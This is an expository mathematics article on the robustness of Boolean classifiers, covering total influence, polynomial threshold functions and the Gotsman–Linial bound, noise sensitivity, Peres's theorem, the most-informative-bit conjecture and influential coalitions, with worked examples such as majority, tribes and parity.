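A linear filter cannot give extra points for a combination of words. A polynomial threshold function of degree d can, because its score may include products of up to d bits. For example, the tribes classifier with five blocks of three bits has degree 3. For each block, the product of the three factors (1 − x_i)/2 is 1 if all three bits are −1 and 0 otherwise, and the classifier compares the sum of the five products with 1/2. Every classifier on n bits is a polynomial threshold function of degree n, because its Fourier expansion can serve as the score. This includes parity, whose total influence is n, so any limit on total influence must grow with d.

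In 1994 Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured that the extreme case is a classifier whose answer depends only on how many bits are −1 and switches at d consecutive steps in the middle of the range. With one switch, this classifier is majority. On 15 bits, two switches give a total influence of 5.89 and three give 8.64. With 15 switches, the answer alternates at every step, so the classifier is parity. As long as d is much smaller than √n, each switch adds roughly √(2n/π), and the total influence is of order d√n.

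Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, notes that Gotsman and Linial already knew the case of degree 1. Higher degrees resisted for 15 years. The first bounds that improved on the trivial limit n came in 2009, from two groups working independently, who later merged their papers. One of these bounds was of order n^(1−1/(4d+6)). For a polynomial of degree 2 in a million bits, and leaving out constant factors, that is about 370,000, against a conjectured value in the low thousands. The exponent also crept towards 1 as the degree grew. Kane then brought it down to just above 5/6 for every degree, and in 2012 he reached

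I[f] ≤ √n · (log n)^(O(d log d)) · 2^(O(d² log d)).

For any fixed degree, Kane's bound matches the conjecture except for a power of log n. His method divides the coordinates into b blocks of roughly equal size and sets all the bits outside one block at random, which leaves a smaller polynomial, and so a smaller classifier, on that block. The total influence of the original classifier is the sum, over the blocks, of the average total influence of these smaller classifiers. Kane showed that for all but about √b of the blocks, the smaller polynomial usually varies so little around its mean that its sign is almost constant, so these blocks contribute almost nothing. The remaining √b blocks have n/b coordinates each, and the same argument applies to them. Each round therefore replaces n by n/b and adds a factor of √b, which gives √n in the end. The power of log n comes from the losses that accumulate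 over the rounds.

Meanwhile, the conjecture had turned out to be false in its exact form, since the middle-layers classifier does not always have the largest total influence. Grebennikov credits the refutation to a 2018 paper by Brynmor Chapman and to Kim, Maldonado and Wellens, who studied degree 2 in 2017. Their work left open the weaker statement that the total influence is at most a constant times d√n, which is the part that matters for robustness.

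OpenAI proved this in autumn 2026 using an internal model. The proof is one of many results in its 6 October release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and is listed in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The new bound has no logarithms and grows only linearly with the degree. It also limits the noise sensitivity of these classifiers.

### Multiplication as a matrix

A closely related proof is short enough to follow in full. GPT-6 Pro found it on its own while working on a different question, how often a polynomial in random signs can equal exactly zero, and Grebennikov (2026) wrote it up in *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem*. Its key step bounds the total influence of a ratio of polynomials.

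Let f = p/q, where p and q have degree at most d and q is never zero on the cube, and suppose that f always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying functions on the cube by f is a linear operation, so a 2^n × 2^n matrix describes it. The rows and columns correspond to sets of bits, and column T lists the Fourier coefficients of f · x_T. Since each bit squares to 1, the product of x_S and x_T is x_{S△T}, where S△T is the set of bits in exactly one of S and T. The entry in row S and column T is therefore f̂(S△T), and each Fourier coefficient of f appears in the matrix 2^n times.

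For a cutoff k, the proof keeps only the block whose columns are sets of at most k bits and whose rows are sets of more than k bits. This block measures how much multiplying by f turns short products into long ones. Multiplying by a classifier of high average degree does this a lot, so the classifier's blocks contain large entries, but the proof shows that they can't be very large.

The sum of the squared entries of a matrix is at most its rank (the number of independent columns) times the square of the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Multiplying by f never lengthens a vector, since f lies between −1 and 1, so the sum for each block is at most its rank. The rank is low because f is a ratio p/q. If g is any polynomial of degree at most k − d, then qg and f · qg = pg both have degree at most k, so the block sends qg to zero. There is one independent choice of g for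 each set of at most k − d bits, so the rank is at most the number of sets with between k − d + 1 and k bits. When the ranks are added over the cutoffs from 0 to n − 1, each set counts at most d times, so the squared entries of all the blocks add up to at most d · 2^n.

The other half of the proof counts the same entries by coefficient. The square f̂(U)² appears in a block for each set T such that T has at most k members and T△U has more. Over all cutoffs, T contributes the difference |T△U| − |T| if this is positive, and 0 if not. For a random T, each member of U is equally likely to be in T or not, so the difference is a sum of |U| random signs. The average of its positive part is about √(|U|/(2π)). Dividing everything by 2^n gives, approximately,

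Σ √(|U|/(2π)) · f̂(U)² ≤ d, summed over all sets U.

We can check this quickly with a dictator, which has d = 1 and all its weight on one bit. The positive part of a single random sign averages 1/2, which is below 1.

Total influence weights each square by |U| where this sum has √|U|. Since |U| is at most √n · √|U|, the result is

I[f] ≤ √(2π) · d√n, or about 2.5 · d√n,

with a correction that vanishes as n grows.

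This covers any classifier that tests whether a polynomial p is nonzero, such as one that flags an input when its numbers of +1s and −1s differ. For tiny ε, the ratio p/(p + ε) is nearly 1 where p is nonzero and exactly 0 where p is zero, so it approximates the classifier as closely as needed. For such classifiers, Grebennikov also shows that the constant 2.5 is at most π/2 times too large.

It does not cover the sign of p. The sign is p/|p|, and |p| usually has high degree even when p has low degree, so the step that made the rank small no longer works. Grebennikov writes that his theorem does not appear strong enough to give the Gotsman–Linial bound. According to a note he added on 7 October, OpenAI's proof uses roughly similar ideas together with several additional ingredients.

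### A few inputs with many pivotal coordinates

Total influence, like the influence of a single coordinate, hides large differences between inputs. Majority on 9,999 bits has an average sensitivity of about 80, but the sensitivity is 5,000 on the 1.6% of inputs where the bits split 5,000 to 4,999, and 0 on the rest.

Chang, Slote and colleagues (2026), in *The estimates for Boolean surface area of polynomial threshold functions*, give less weight to such extreme inputs by taking the square root of the sensitivity at each input before averaging. The resulting average is about 1.13 for majority, however many bits there are, and √n for parity. Their main theorem is that this average is at most a fixed power of log n for every polynomial threshold function of fixed degree, although the ordinary average can be of order √n.

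For exponents below 1/2, they bound the average of the sensitivity raised to that power by a limit that does not depend on n. So for each degree there is a number, the same for all n, such that 99% of inputs have at most that many pivotal coordinates. When a low-degree threshold classifier has a large total influence, most of it comes from a small share of inputs right at the boundary, each with many pivotal coordinates.

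## Noise sensitivity and its relation to total influence

Total influence describes what happens when one randomly chosen bit flips. A dirty scanner or a careless typist alters many bits at once, and the number varies from one input to the next. Noise sensitivity measures how often a classifier's answer changes under this kind of damage. Draw x uniformly from the strings of n bits, and let y be a copy of x in which each bit flips independently with probability δ, where δ is at most 1/2. Then

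NS_δ[f] = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(y)].

For 3-bit majority at δ = 0.1, the output changes with probability 0.172 at each of the six inputs with a two-to-one split and 0.028 at each of the two unanimous inputs. The average over all eight, NS_0.1, is 0.136.

### The Fourier formula

The product f(x) · f(y) is +1 if the two answers agree and −1 if they differ, so its average is 1 − 2 · NS_δ[f]. Put the Fourier expansion in place of each factor. This gives a sum of terms f̂(S) · f̂(T) · x_S · y_T over all pairs of sets. If some bit belongs to only one of S and T, it is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the others do, and the term averages to 0. If S = T, the term contains the product x_i · y_i for each member of S. This product is −1 if the noise flips bit i and +1 if not, so it averages 1 − 2δ, and the bits are independent. What remains is

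NS_δ[f] = ½ · (1 − Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| · f̂(S)²), summed over all sets S.

The 3-bit majority function has weight 3/4 on single bits and 1/4 on the triple, so at δ = 0.1 the formula again gives ½ · (1 − 3/4 · 0.8 − 1/4 · 0.512) = 0.136.

The factor (1 − 2δ)^|S| shrinks quickly as S grows. At δ = 0.1 it is 0.8 for a single bit, 0.33 for a product of five and 0.035 for a product of fifteen. A classifier therefore withstands noise better when more of its weight is on small sets. The constant term has |S| = 0 and does not shrink, so a classifier that almost always gives the same answer has low noise sensitivity.

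### Total influence is the slope at zero

The derivative of (1 − 2δ)^|S| at δ = 0 is −2|S|. Differentiating the formula term by term gives Σ |S| · f̂(S)², which is the total influence. So for a small enough noise rate,

NS_δ[f] ≈ δ · I[f].

The true value never lies above this line. For δ between 0 and 1/2, each function (1 − 2δ)^|S| curves upwards, so NS_δ curves downwards and stays below its tangent at zero:

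NS_δ[f] ≤ δ · I[f].

Another proof avoids Fourier coefficients by applying the noise one coordinate at a time. The string is uniformly random at every stage, so the probability that coordinate i flips and thereby changes the value of f is δ · Inf_i[f]. The expected number of changes is the sum of these probabilities, δ · I[f]. The final value can differ from the first only if at least one change occurs, and the probability of that is at most the expected number of changes.

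The same formula also gives a lower bound. Every nonempty set has at least one member, so its weight is multiplied by at most 1 − 2δ, and NS_δ[f] ≥ δ · Var[f]. A balanced classifier therefore changes its answer with probability at least δ. A dictator attains this bound because its answer changes exactly when its own bit flips.

At noise rate 1/n, where one bit flips on average, noise sensitivity also gives an upper bound on total influence. The shrinkage 1 − (1 − 2/n)^k rises with k ever more slowly, so for k between 0 and n it is at least k/n times its value at k = n, and that value is at least 1 − e^−2, or 0.865. Put this into the formula for every set, and the result is

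I[f] ≤ 2.32 · n · NS_{1/n}[f].

The constant 2.31 is close to the best possible. For parity, noise sensitivity at rate 1/n approaches 0.432 as n grows, so 2.31 · n · NS_{1/n} is close to n, which is parity's total influence. Together, the two bounds show that n · NS_{1/n} and total influence are equal up to a constant factor. Any behavior under noise that total influence fails to predict must therefore occur at noise rates well above 1/n.

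### Where the line stops being useful

| Classifier | 15 bits, δ = 0.1: δ · I | NS | 1,001 bits, δ = 0.01: δ · I | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Majority | 0.314 | 0.188 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Parity | 1.5 | 0.482 | 10 | 0.500 |
| AND | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Tribes | 0.220 | 0.184 | 0.051 | 0.048 |

At δ = 0.01, δ times the total influence overestimates the noise sensitivity of majority on 1,001 bits fourfold. About ten bits flip between x and its noisy copy y, and if they flip one at a time, the answer changes 0.25 times on average. Most of these changes cancel out. When the vote is nearly tied, successive flips can change the answer several times, and the final answer differs from the original only if the number of changes is odd.

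The limit for large n has an exact form, which Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, derives in a few lines. The sum of the bits of x, divided by √n, approaches a normal random variable, and so does the sum for y. The correlation between them is 1 − 2δ. Such a pair behaves like the horizontal coordinates of a random point in the plane before and after a rotation by the angle whose cosine is 1 − 2δ. The random point is equally likely to lie in any direction, and the rotation changes the sign of its horizontal coordinate with probability equal to the angle divided by π. Hence

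NS_δ[majority] → arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, which is about (2/π) · √δ for small δ.

At δ = 0.01 this gives 0.064, and majority on 1,001 bits is already close to that value. The total influence of majority grows like √n, so the line becomes steeper as bits are added, while the noise sensitivity converges to a value that doesn't depend on n. The margin of a random vote is typically of order √n, and noise moves it by about 2√(δn), so noise mostly overturns votes whose margin was smaller than that. The share of such votes is of order √δ, regardless of n.

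### Peres's theorem

Every linear threshold function has this stability. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (2000), in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions And Applications to Percolation*, proved that noise at rate δ changes the answer with probability at most a constant times δ^(1/4), whatever the weights and the threshold, and asked for the best exponent. Peres proved that it is 1/2:

NS_δ[f] ≤ 2√δ for every linear threshold function f.

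His proof divides the coordinates into random blocks. For many kinds of classifier, a slightly simplified version turns any bound on total influence into a bound on noise sensitivity.

Let δ = 1/m for a whole number m. Assign each coordinate independently and uniformly at random to one of m groups, then draw a random string z and a random sign for each group. Multiply each bit of z by its group's sign to get x, which is uniformly random. Reversing one group's sign flips exactly that group's bits. Each coordinate is in that group independently with probability 1/m, so the reversal applies noise to x at rate δ.

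Now fix the groups and z, and let only the signs vary. The answer f(x) becomes a Boolean classifier F of m bits, the group signs. Reversing one randomly chosen sign changes F with probability I[F]/m, so

NS_{1/m}[f] = the average of I[F]/m over the groupings and the strings z.

If f is a linear threshold function of n bits, F is a linear threshold function of m bits, because each group contributes a fixed number times its sign to the weighted sum. The total influence of F is then at most about √(2m/π), the value for majority. Dividing by m bounds the noise sensitivity at rate δ = 1/m by about √(2/π) · √δ, or 0.8√δ. For a rate between 1/(m+1) and 1/m, the value at 1/m is an upper bound, which makes the constant slightly larger.

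The argument gives a much better bound than the line because it applies total influence to a classifier of 1/δ bits instead of the original n. For a linear spam filter with 10,000 words and a noise rate of 1%, total influence can be as high as 80, so the line gives an upper bound of 0.8 on noise sensitivity, which rules out nothing. With 100 groups, the bound is 0.08, and it would still be 0.08 with ten million words. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) uses Peres's bound to show that averaging a linear threshold function's answer over noisy copies of the input changes it little.

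Peres's constant is about 1.25 times the value for majority at small δ. He asked whether majority is the most noise-sensitive linear classifier when δ is small and n is large. The stronger claim that majority is the least stable linear classifier for every number of bits and every noise rate is false. *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture* (2022) lists a counterexample that Jain published in 2017. In a simple five-bit example, two voters have two votes each and three voters have one vote each. When the two large voters agree, they decide, and when they disagree, the other three decide by majority. The Fourier weights of this rule are 0.6875 on single bits, 0.25 on triples and 0.0625 on all five, compared with 0.703, 0.156 and 0.141 for 5-bit majority. Putting both sets of weights into the formula shows that the weighted rule changes its answer more often than majority at every noise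 rate between about 0.276 and 0.5. The margin is tiny (0.430 against 0.429 at δ = 0.4), and majority is more sensitive at lower rates, so the example does not answer Peres's question about small rates.

### Polynomials of higher degree

The grouping argument works just as well if f is a polynomial threshold function of degree d. A product of up to d bits turns into a fixed number times a product of up to d group signs, so F has degree at most d as well. The Gotsman–Linial bound, in the form that Grebennikov states, limits the total influence of F to order d√m. Dividing by m gives

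NS_δ[f] of order at most d√δ,

again without any dependence on n. A classifier with a score of fixed degree is therefore stable against noise no matter how many inputs it reads. When d√δ reaches 1 the bound is empty, and this is as it should be, because parity has degree n.

Bounds on noise sensitivity can also be used to bound average sensitivity. *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009) does this using the inequality at noise rate 1/n. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) also treats the two quantities together. For threshold functions of a given degree, bounding one is equivalent to bounding the other up to constants, because grouping coordinates turns a bound on average sensitivity into one on noise sensitivity, and the inequality at rate 1/n gives the converse.

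### Tribes against majority

Total influence nevertheless ranks some classifiers in the wrong order. Let a tribes classifier have s blocks of w bits. In a given block, the chance that neither x nor y is all −1 is 1 − 2 · 2^−w + 2^−w · (1 − δ)^w, because x and y are each all −1 with probability 2^−w, and both are with probability 2^−w · (1 − δ)^w. Raising this to the power s gives the chance that both answers are +1, and the noise sensitivity is twice the difference between the chance that f(x) = +1 and the chance that both are. If the classifier is balanced and the blocks are not too short, this comes to approximately

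NS_δ[tribes] ≈ 1 − ½ · 2^((1 − δ)^w).

The table compares the two classifiers at δ = 0.1. The largest example has 726,817 blocks of 20 bits.

| Bits | Total influence, tribes | Total influence, majority | NS, tribes | NS, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.20 | 3.14 | 0.184 | 0.188 |
| 1,001 | 5.14 | 25.3 | 0.290 | 0.205 |
| 14.5 million | 13.9 | 3,042 | 0.456 | 0.205 |

On 14.5 million bits, majority has more than 200 times the total influence of tribes, so it is more than 200 times as likely to change its answer when a single random bit flips. But when a tenth of the bits flip, tribes changes its answer nearly half the time, and majority only a fifth of the time. The two are equally likely to change their answers at a noise rate of about 0.2%.

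Tribes is more sensitive to noise than majority because when it outputs −1, usually only one or two blocks are all −1. A block of 20 bits survives noise at rate 0.1 with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, and the noise also creates new all −1 blocks unrelated to the original output. As blocks get longer, the output after noise depends less on the original output. Majority depends on the sum of all the bits, and noise shifts that sum by only a fraction of its usual size.

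### Sensitive and stable families

The behaviour of tribes is a property of a family of classifiers, one for each size n. Garban and Steif (2011) give the standard definitions in *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*. A family is noise sensitive if, for every fixed noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, the average of f(x) · f(y) minus the square of the average of f tends to 0 as n grows, so the noisy answer gives almost no information about the original. It is noise stable if NS_δ[f] tends to 0 as δ tends to 0, uniformly in n.

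The Fourier weights determine both properties. The quantity in the first definition is the sum of (1 − 2δ)^|S| · f̂(S)² over the nonempty sets. It tends to 0 exactly when the total weight on sets of each fixed size does, because the factor (1 − 2δ)^|S| is small for large sets. A family is stable exactly when, for every ε > 0, there is a size k such that the weight on sets larger than k is below ε for every n. Majority is stable, and Garban and Steif give its limiting weights as about 64% on single bits, 11% on triples and 5% on sets of five. Parity is noise sensitive because all its weight is on a set of size n. Linear threshold functions together form one stable family, by Peres's theorem, and so do polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree. Tribes does not contradict this, because its degree is the block length, which grows with n.

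Some families are neither noise sensitive nor noise stable. One example starts from a classifier that Benjamini and colleagues study, which reports whether a path of open links connects the left side of a grid to the right when each link is open or closed at random. That classifier's family is noise sensitive on its own. If the classifier instead answers "yes" only when such a path exists and most links are open, noise destroys only part of the information in its answer.

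AND is both noise sensitive and noise stable under these definitions, because they average over all inputs and AND gives the same answer on all but one. For classifiers whose rarer answer has a vanishing probability μ, *Global hypercontractivity and its applications* (2021) uses a stricter definition of noise sensitivity, which requires the chance that x and y both get the rare answer to be small compared with μ. AND meets this definition too. If x is all −1, its noisy copy y is also all −1 with probability (1 − δ)^n, which is 21% for 15 bits at δ = 0.1 and about 0.004% for 1,001 bits at δ = 0.01. So a filter that flags only messages containing every word on a long list looks robust on average, but almost every message it flags would escape after slight damage.

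### The theorem of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm

Calculating noise sensitivity exactly, as for tribes, is rarely possible. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm found a condition on the influences alone:

if Inf_1[f]² + Inf_2[f]² + … + Inf_n[f]² tends to 0 as n grows, the family is noise sensitive.

For monotone classifiers the converse also holds, so they are noise sensitive exactly when the sum of squared influences tends to 0. For majority, each influence is about √(2/(πn)), so the squares add up to about 2/π, or 0.64, for large n. For tribes the sum is about (ln n)²/n, which tends to 0. The actual sum is 0.32 for 15 bits, 0.026 for 1,001 bits and 0.000013 for the 14.5 million bits above. Parity shows that the converse can fail without monotonicity, since it is noise sensitive even though its sum of squares is n, the largest possible value.

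The converse holds for monotone classifiers, whose influences are their single-bit Fourier coefficients, so the sum of the squared influences is the Fourier weight on single bits. If this weight stays above some constant c > 0, the average of f(x) · f(y) exceeds the square of the average of f by at least (1 − 2δ) · c, so the noisy answer always retains some information about the original one.

The forward direction is harder, since it must show that small influences also leave little weight on pairs, triples and every other fixed size. It rests on a general fact about polynomials in random bits: a function that is 0 on nearly all inputs cannot have much of its weight on small sets. The discrete derivative D_i f is such a function when bit i has small influence, because it is nonzero only where the bit is pivotal. An inequality named after Bonami, Gross and Beckner, which Garban and Steif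 prove, makes this precise. In one case it states that

Σ f̂(S)² / 3^(|S| − 1) ≤ Inf_i[f]^(3/2), summed over the sets S that contain i.

When we sum this inequality over all coordinates, each set of size k appears k times on the left, so the total weight on sets of size k is at most 3^(k−1)/k times the sum of the 3/2 powers of the influences. For tribes that sum is about (ln n)^(3/2)/√n, which tends to 0, so the weight on sets of any fixed size does too. But the full theorem assumes only that the sum of the squared influences tends to 0, and to prove it Benjamini and colleagues needed a finer method due to Michel Talagrand.

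They also show that when the sum of squared influences falls as fast as a power of 1/n, the outputs on the original and noisy inputs become nearly uncorrelated even at noise rates δ that shrink with n, as long as δ · log n goes to infinity. Tribes requires this much noise because a block of about log n bits has a non-negligible chance of remaining unchanged unless δ · log n is large.

They comment that a monotone classifier that treats all bits alike is, "quite paradoxically", least sensitive to noise when the influence of each bit is largest. This makes sense because the influence of a bit on a monotone classifier can be read as its correlation with the output. Noise leaves most bits unchanged, so when these correlations are large, the noisy input still carries much of the information about the original output. They also show that a monotone family is noise sensitive exactly when its correlation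 with every weighted majority vote tends to 0. A monotone classifier therefore retains information under noise only to the extent that it resembles a linear threshold function.

Total influence and noise sensitivity therefore measure different kinds of robustness. Total influence measures how sensitive a filter is to a single flipped bit. At a constant error rate per bit, the robustness of a monotone filter depends on whether the sum of squared influences is large. "Noise sensitive" also describes a limit as the number of bits grows, which a classifier of ordinary size may not have reached. On 1,001 bits, tribes changes its answer 29% of the time at δ = 0.1, whereas it would give different answers to two unrelated inputs 44% of the time.

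### Why learning theory uses noise sensitivity

A classifier with low noise sensitivity is easy to approximate by a polynomial of low degree. For a set with at least 1/δ members, the factor (1 − 2δ)^|S| is at most e^−2, so each unit of weight on such sets contributes at least 0.43 to NS_δ. Therefore

the weight on sets of size 1/δ or more is at most 2.32 · NS_δ[f].

A linear threshold function has noise sensitivity at most 1/√k at rate 1/k, so its Fourier weight on sets of size k or more is at most 2.32/√k.

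This leads to a way of learning a classifier from examples. A program can use random inputs labeled with their answers to estimate the Fourier coefficients of all sets of fewer than k bits, of which there are at most about n^k. It adds up the corresponding terms to get a polynomial g and predicts the sign of g. Wherever the prediction is wrong, g differs from the true answer f by at least 1, so the share of wrong predictions is at most the average of (f − g)². By Parseval's identity, this average equals the Fourier weight of f on sets of k or more bits plus the sum of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients. For a linear threshold function, taking k to be about 5.4/ε² keeps the weight on those larger sets below ε and gives a running time of n^(O(1/ε²)).

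Faster methods exist for a single linear classifier. The Fourier method is useful for combinations of them, where those methods break down. Peres recalls that after he described his proof to O'Donnell, O'Donnell worked out extensions and applications to learning with Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio, which they published in 2004 in a paper on intersections and thresholds of halfspaces. (A halfspace is another name for a linear threshold function.)

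*Fooling Thresholds of Halfspaces* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the noise sensitivity of a vote among linear filters. Suppose m filters check each message, which counts as spam if at least k of them flag it. For k up to m/2, the noise sensitivity of the combined filter is at most of order k · √(δ · log(m/k)). The case k = 1, where one flag is enough, was already known. The proof reduces other values of k to this case by keeping each filter independently with probability 1/k. If the original message has at least k flags and the noisy copy has at most k − 1, some filter flags only the original. The chance of keeping that filter and dropping every filter that flags the noisy copy is at least 1/k · (1 − 1/k)^(k−1), which is more than 1/(2.72k). When this happens, the "at least one flag" rule gives different answers for the two messages on the remaining filters. So the combined filter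 changes its answer at most about 2.72k times as often as a random selection of filters does under that rule. The paper also gives examples showing that the dependence on k is close to the best possible. The resulting learning time is n raised to a power of order k² · log(m/k)/ε², so the method is practical only for small k and moderate accuracy.

The Fourier method's guarantee assumes uniformly random inputs.

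### The most informative bit

Since a balanced classifier has noise sensitivity at least δ, no balanced classifier agrees with itself under noise more often than a dictator does. Kumar and Courtade asked a subtler question in 2013. Suppose an observer sees the whole noisy string y and wants to know the answer f(x). How much does y tell about it, and for which f is this amount largest? Information theory measures the amount in bits, as the average drop in uncertainty about f(x) when the observer learns y. Before seeing y, the observer is uncertain about a balanced answer by one bit. For a dictator, the noisy string tells

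1 − H(δ) bits, where H(δ) = δ log2(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log2(1/(1 − δ)).

At δ = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits. Kumar and Courtade conjectured that no Boolean classifier on any number of bits does better.

Mahdavifar and Beirami point out in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond* (2026) that maximising the information a noisy input y gives about f(x) differs from maximising noise stability, because y can reveal more about f(x) than f(y) does. For majority, a lopsided noisy vote makes the original result nearly certain, while a close one leaves it open. With many voters and δ = 0.1, the noisy result alone gives 0.27 bits about the true result, and the full noisy vote gives about 0.38. The one-line argument for noise sensitivity does not account for this extra information. The parity of two bits, by comparison, gives 0.32 bits.

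Partial results accumulated for over a decade. Kumar and Courtade checked classifiers of up to seven bits by computer, and Samorodnitsky proved the conjecture for noise rates close to 1/2. The full conjecture was still open in January 2026, when *Progress on the Courtade-Kumar Conjecture* (Javanmard and Woodruff, 2026) proved a related bound. It showed that for every classifier, the information that each noisy bit gives separately about the answer adds up to at most 1 − H(δ).

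In September 2026 two groups posted complete proofs at the same time. Chen, Gohari and colleagues (2026), in *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture*, follow the observer's remaining uncertainty as the noise rate rises. This uncertainty grows at a rate given by a sum over the edges of the cube, and an edge adds more when the observer's estimates at its two ends are further apart. They cut the cube in half along one coordinate and use induction, as in the proof of the edge-isoperimetric inequality, which reduces the problem to a single inequality about pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1. They proved this inequality partly by computer, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the entire argument. Vu and Tran (2026), in *Dictators are most informative*, instead bound the growth of uncertainty in terms of the influences. Mahdavifar and Beirami supplied another proof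 with a Lean version, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a family of papers on the same conjecture.

Vu and Tran explain why very low noise is the hardest case. When δ = 0, the observer knows x, and every balanced classifier gives one full bit. Parity then ties with the dictator, although it disagrees with every bit half the time, so a proof must show that the dictator gives more information as soon as there is any noise. They also prove that if a classifier gives only ε less information than the dictator, it agrees with some bit, or with its negation, on all but a share of inputs proportional to ε. The constant is so large that at δ = 0.1 the theorem is vacuous unless ε is below about 3 × 10^−10 bits.

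The natural extension to summaries of more than one bit is false in general. Keeping k of the original bits is not always the best way to summarise a random string in k bits so that a noisy copy of the string gives as much information as possible about the summary. Chandar and Tchamkerten found counterexamples for every k from 11 upwards. Mahdavifar and Beirami lowered this threshold to 8 and conjecture that keeping the original bits is best for k from 2 to 7.

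## How influence is spread among the coordinates

A balanced classifier has total influence at least 1, so its n coordinates have an average influence of at least 1/n. A designer might hope to keep every coordinate close to 1/n, so that corrupting any single bit rarely changes the output. Each bit of majority has a much larger influence, about 0.8/√n. Tribes comes much closer, at about ln n / n. In 1988 Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that every balanced classifier has a coordinate with influence at least of order log n / n, so none can improve on tribes by more than a constant factor.

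### Why the influences cannot all be tiny

The proof applies a noise operator T to the classifier's derivatives. For a function g, Tg(x) is the average of g(y), where y is x with each bit flipped independently with probability δ. This averaging shrinks each bit in a product by the factor ρ = 1 − 2δ, so T multiplies the Fourier coefficient of a set S by ρ^|S|.

Averaging flattens peaks, and a function that is nonzero on only a few inputs is all peaks. The hypercontractive inequality, which is the general form of the Bonami–Gross–Beckner inequality, gives the minimum amount of flattening:

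(average of (Tg)²)^(1/2) ≤ (average of |g|^(1+ρ²))^(1/(1+ρ²)).

Suppose g is 1 on a share τ of the inputs and 0 elsewhere, and choose ρ² = 1/3. The average of g² is τ, but the average of (Tg)² is at most τ^(3/2). Applying T twice amounts to noise that flips each bit with probability 1/3. So if a set contains a share τ of all strings, applying this noise to a random member gives a string in the set with probability at most √τ. For a set that contains one in a million strings, this probability is at most 0.1%.

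Applied to the derivative D_i f, which is nonzero on a share Inf_i[f] of the inputs, the hypercontractive inequality gives the bound behind Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm's theorem, with Inf_i[f]^(3/2) on its right side. Now suppose that every influence is at most τ. Then Inf_i^(3/2) is at most √τ · Inf_i, and adding the bound over all coordinates gives

Σ |S| · f̂(S)² / 3^(|S|−1) ≤ √τ · I[f], summed over all sets S.

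The left side cannot be very small. The average set size is I[f], so at least half the Fourier weight is on sets of at most 2I[f] members, and a balanced classifier has no weight on the empty set. The factor |S|/3^(|S|−1) falls as S grows, so for these sets it is at least 2I/3^(2I−1), and the left side is at least I/3^(2I−1). Cancelling I and squaring leaves

τ ≥ 9/81^I.

If the total influence I is at least 0.2 ln n, the average influence is at least 0.2 ln n / n. If I is smaller, then 81^I is below n^0.88, so some coordinate has influence above 9/n^0.88, which is larger than 0.2 ln n / n. In both cases, some coordinate has influence at least 0.2 ln n / n, about a fifth of each coordinate's influence in the tribes function.

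The inequality τ ≥ 9/81^I also shows a drawback of low total influence. If a designer reduces the number of pivotal coordinates on a typical input, the remaining influence must fall on fewer bits. Still, the influence guaranteed for a single coordinate is small. With 10,000 words, 0.2 ln n / n is about 0.0002.

### Groups whose positions are fixed in advance

The theorem has stronger consequences when an attacker controls several coordinates. Ben-Or and Linial defined the influence of a group of coordinates as the probability that, when all the bits outside the group are drawn at random, the group can still produce either answer by choosing its own bits. For a single coordinate, this is the ordinary influence.

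*A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) separately measures how much a group can raise the probability of −1 and how much it can raise the probability of +1 by choosing its bits after seeing the rest. The two gains add up to the group's influence. They can be very unequal, as the five classifiers on 1,001 bits show.

| Classifier on 1,001 bits | Smallest group that gets −1 at least 95% of the time | Smallest group that gets +1 at least 95% of the time |
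|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 51 | 51 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1,001 | 0 |
| Tribes, 143 blocks of seven | 7 | 137 |

Each bit of this tribes classifier has only a fifth as much influence as a bit in majority, but the seven bits of any one block can always force the output to −1. Forcing +1 is much harder, because it requires controlling a bit in nearly every block.

For any balanced classifier, either answer, and any fixed ε, some group of order n/log n coordinates can force that answer with probability 1 − ε. Suppose the classifier is monotone and the attacker wants +1. Fixing the most influential coordinate to +1 raises the chance of +1 by half that coordinate's influence, and the attacker then repeats this on the remaining classifier. Let q be the remaining chance of −1. For classifiers that are not balanced, the Kahn–Kalai–Linial bound is multiplied by the variance,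 which is at least 2q when q is at most 1/2. Each step therefore reduces q by at least a fraction of order (log n)/n, and q falls below ε after about (n/log n) · ln(1/ε) steps, up to a constant. To make q tend to 0 as n grows, the group has to be larger than n/log n by a factor that also grows, but this factor can grow arbitrarily slowly. The result extends to classifiers that are not monotone, because a rearrangement argument turns any classifier into an equally balanced monotone one in which no group has more power than before.

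Nobody knows whether n/log n is the right order. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani cite a 1993 construction by Miklós Ajtai and Linial, an almost balanced classifier on which no group of up to a constant times n/(log n)² coordinates can shift the probability of either answer by more than a small amount. For a million bits, ignoring constants, n/log n is about 50,000 and n/(log n)² is about 2,500.

This attacker chooses positions before the input exists, and sees the other bits before setting its own. An example is someone who controls 50 particular sensors out of 1,001. An adversary who sees the input first can choose different positions each time and needs far fewer. To turn a −1 of the tribes classifier into a +1, it usually has to break only one or two blocks that are all −1, whereas the attacker with fixed positions has to control bits in 137 blocks.

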